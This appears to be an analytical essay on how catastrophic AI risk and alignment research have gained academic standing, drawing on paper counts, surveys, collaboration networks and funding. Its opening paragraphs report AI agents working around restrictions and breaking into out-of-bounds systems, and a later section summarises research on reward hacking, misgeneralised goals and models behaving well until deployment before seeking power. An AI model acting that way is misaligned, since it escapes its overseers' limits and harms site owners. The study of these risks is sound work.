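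In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The report is undramatic, and the incidents it describes are far less serious than extinction, but it is the type of evidence that the 2009 panel lacked and that researchers in Gates's and Field's studies kept asking for.

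The sceptic Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the design behind modern language models and runs the AI company Cohere, described the Hugging Face break-in as an agent carrying out a security task in a badly secured test environment. A reader who replied to Lambert thought it showed a substantial risk of losing control of AI even without self-improvement, and quoted outside investigators as finding that the agents knew the target was out of bounds and rarely let that stop them. Both could be right about the facts, since poor security let the agents out and the agents also ignored their limits.

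Between 2009 and the summer of 2026, the topic's standing among computer scientists rose overall, with a pause or dip after 2023. This makes it unlikely that dramatic warnings were steadily ruining it, although, as with the surveys, improving AI capabilities could have hidden a milder backlash. It is too early to judge the effect of the alarm of September 2026, because the November survey that Sandle reported followed real break-ins as well as frightening posts.

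## Alignment's standing measured by papers, venues and collaborations

The academic credibility of catastrophic AI risk also depends on what researchers publish, fund and hire for, which can differ from what they say in surveys and public arguments.

### Restating the problem in machine-learning terms

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described the danger from AI in a way that did not depend on superintelligence. The paper dealt with accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces unexpected harmful results. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It should throw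 away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask someone about every object. It should experiment with mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory. For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that readers could start at once.

Public discussion of AI risk had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately chose a milder framing. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. The milder framing was also easier for critics to work with. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases to find out what the 2016 categories leave out. However, the 2016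 paper was milder in both claim and tone, so its influence can't show that tone alone wins academics over.

A paper that retains the claim of catastrophic risk is a better test. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argued that AI with human-level general ability could end up seeking power at humanity's expense if developers trained it by current methods. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper after peer review.

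Their argument starts with training on human ratings, which reward a system for appearing to do well. In one experiment, a simulated claw meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A system that knows enough about its own training could limit its cheating to cases its raters won't notice. A system could also learn the wrong goal even when the ratings are correct. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening boxes with keys when keys were scarce. Once keys became plentiful, the program kept collecting far more than it could use.

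The last step applies instrumental convergence to training. A system with a wrong long-term goal would have a reason to behave well until its developers released it unchanged, and to seek power afterwards. As partial evidence, Ngo and his co-authors reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own design and training, and could identify which news articles were too recent to have been in its training data. These results suggest that a model could distinguish training from use, but not that it has a hidden goal.

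Ngo posted an early version on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022 under the same title, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. The table compares that post with the conference paper and with Yudkowsky and Soares's popular book.

| | Forum post, 2022 | ICLR paper, 2024 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainty** | Such AI "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | Such AI "could" learn them | Disaster follows if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |
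| **Worst outcome** | A threat to humanity's survival | Humanity loses power to AI | Everyone dies |
| **Evidence** | Reasoning and published examples | The same, with tests of GPT-4 | Argument for general readers |
| **Remedy** | Research | Research | A treaty against building it |

The conference paper calls the systems "hypothetical" and says that many of its concepts are abstract or informal. But it calls releasing power-seeking AI an "unacceptable risk", whether or not anyone can predict how the AI would take power. It lists possible ways this could happen in an appendix. The preprint, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) kept updating, includes them in the main text, along with the phrase "an existential threat to humanity". The difference could be due to caution or a lack of space, since the main text of the conference paper fills nine pages.

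The paper's acceptance at ICLR shows that reviewers at a mainstream conference would accept a claim about catastrophic risk in a hedged, technical form. Other changes besides the hedging may explain the acceptance, because between 2022 and 2024 the paper also gained two authors and new evidence, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

### How many papers there are

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 until the summer of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The annual number rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even without NeurIPS in the 2026 figure. As recently as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety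 as a nascent community with workshops at the large conferences but no conference of its own.

The analysis used a fairly narrow definition of safety, centred on advanced AI and misalignment, and put fairness, truthfulness and some work on explaining models' decisions in other categories. But a paper could still count without having much to do with catastrophe. The largest group was 657 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception, and nine were about AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against you. Adding papers on dangerous capabilities, biological risk, the theory of agents and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave brings the total to 133, about 0.2% of all the papers the conferences accepted. That figure probably understates concern about catastrophe, because many people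 study interpretability to detect misaligned goals.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and that annual output rose by 312%. These articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the subject has no authoritative journal, no category in the main research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs in it, so ETO trained a model to find anything related to AI safety or security. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the themes found, so ETO's total includes a lot of work by people who don't think of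 themselves as safety researchers.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller counted safety and ethics papers separately in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches.

| Count | What it includes | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
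| ETO, 2018–2023 | Anything near AI safety or security, including fairness | About 45,000 | About 2% of AI research |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | Safety or ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% of twelve conferences |
| The same search | Safety terms only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| LessWrong analysis, 2019–2026 | Advanced AI and misalignment | 2,328 | 4.2% of three conferences |
| The same analysis | Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and similar topics | 133 | 0.2% |

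ETO uses the broadest definition and counts the most safety papers, but it finds a fairly small share because it compares safety with all AI research, including the many papers that apply AI to other subjects. The share was also about 2% in ETO's previous edition, which covered 2017 to 2022, because AI research as a whole was growing quickly too. Safety's share at the main conferences rose rapidly after 2023, the last year in ETO's estimate.

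The 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh shows how much search terms can shape a review's findings. They searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added others from the references of 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which included a few papers on existential risk. They take this as evidence that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. The conclusion is reasonable for published work, but a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on coping with noisy data.

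### Who writes them

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a safety organisation or funder tracked by the LessWrong analysis. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one. About 85% of the increase in papers therefore came from people with no recorded link to the organised safety community. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the analysis missed perhaps a tenth of the links and covered only the organisations on its list. BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety, paid for the analysis, though this result does little to promote such programmes.

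Under the broad definition, eight of the ten organisations that published the most articles from 2019 to 2024 are universities or academies, according to ETO's *AI safety* page, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. American output rose by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. Much of the public alarm about extinction has been in English, so the faster growth in China is a small reason to doubt that Western popular books drove the increase.

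### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller also mapped who wrote papers with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They found that 83% of collaborations were between two people on the same side, either safety or ethics. If the sides were equal in size and people chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%.

The divide is probably real but less sharp than this figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe these collaborators as working exclusively on one side, yet 51% of the authors in the network had published work with terms from both. Their method also creates some of the clustering, because they labelled authors by their papers, and a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. For someone with only two papers, one joint paper can supply half of the label.

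They also say that communication between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the network as a whole. Another test shows the separation more clearly: chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

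Roytburg and Miller suggest two disagreements behind the gap. One is the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms, and the other is engineers' objection that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Neither is about sensational language. The study also doesn't compare alignment researchers with the rest of machine learning, a comparison that matters more for academic credibility. Alignment researchers could write few papers with ethicists and still have many collaborators elsewhere in computer science.

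### Forums, prizes and patrons

AI safety has also built institutions outside universities. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied its online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities support one another and hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, spends evenings reading safety papers on a forum, and eventually realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments.

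This student would have become a safety researcher without ever needing a professor's approval. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the danger that its members will all come to think alike. Its proposed remedy is for researchers to publish their research materials and let outsiders check them.

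Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* includes testimony that academics shut alignment researchers out and testimony that the researchers chose to leave. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion, which suggests that the community's manner put academics off. Krueger has also written that confident claims on LessWrong lead some established researchers to conclude that people there know very little.

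When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences, they usually said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Rejection was not among their usual answers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for reviewers. Companies also offer access to the best models and far more money. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

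Philanthropic funding made it possible for alignment researchers to leave academia. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. Drexler's supporters had no comparable funder. Some of the money reaches academic research, since 120 of the conference papers in the LessWrong analysis acknowledge Open Philanthropy.

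Exclusion probably mattered more in the early years, when advocates had few credentials and no experiments to offer. More of the separation is now by choice, since conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year. The early exclusion could have lasting effects, because people who learned to write on a forum may never have learned what reviewers expect. Their work then looks amateurish or repeats what others have done. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

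*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and money. In its map of collaborations, individual researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds. The conference counts are consistent with this, since Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 safety papers but lead only 42.

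### Students, posts and public money

Students want to work on the subject. Applications to MATS, which trains alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia is "not hurting for students". In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics had moved into one branch of interpretability because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". If so, some professors have taken up safety topics without changing their minds about the danger.

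The evidence on permanent posts is mostly individual cases. Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016, Krueger has a chair in Montreal, and Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University. These cases show that departments will hire people who do this work, but not how often, or whether a candidate who spoke about extinction at an interview would do worse than one who spoke about reliability. Alignment posts are also hard to count because departments tend to advertise for specialists in machine learning.

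Public funders have been cautious about alignment research. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in it, though the National Science Foundation did offer $20 million for research on safe machine learning in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, backed by companies and charities as well as governments. A government that puts "alignment" in the name of a grant programme is treating it as a proper subject of research. But these sums are small next to Coefficient Giving's funding, even allowing for how much of that goes to policy work and training.

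### What growth in papers leaves open

The share of safety papers at the main conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after the open letters about the dangers of AI. But the alarm, the technology and the commercial need for safety work all arrived within about a year. Most papers at the 2024 conferences were written in 2023, when researchers were also getting used to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Companies suddenly had hundreds of millions of users to protect and needed to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), safeguards and training on human ratings became useful to them whatever anyone thought about extinction.

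Labels may have changed as well, because once safety is fashionable, researchers have a reason to use the word for work that would previously have been called robustness or quality control. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for the related habit of presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Such labelling will easily mislead a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts.

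Publication also reflects the interests of research funders. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If they are right, a rise in safety papers could partly be due to what companies find useful or acceptable, rather than what academics would freely choose to study.

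Safety's actual share of 8.3% doesn't show whether popular warnings increased or reduced the number of papers, because nobody can observe how many there would have been without them. The share might have reached only 4% by 2026 if no frightening book had brought students in, or 12% if none had put professors off.

Rejected papers would be more informative than another count of accepted ones. ICLR publishes the submissions it rejects, along with their reviews, so a researcher could compare safety papers that mention extinction in their introductions with similar papers that don't. The reviews would show whether reviewers objected to the claim, the evidence or the language. The two groups would still differ in authors and quality, but the comparison would measure how academics judge particular texts, which publication counts don't.
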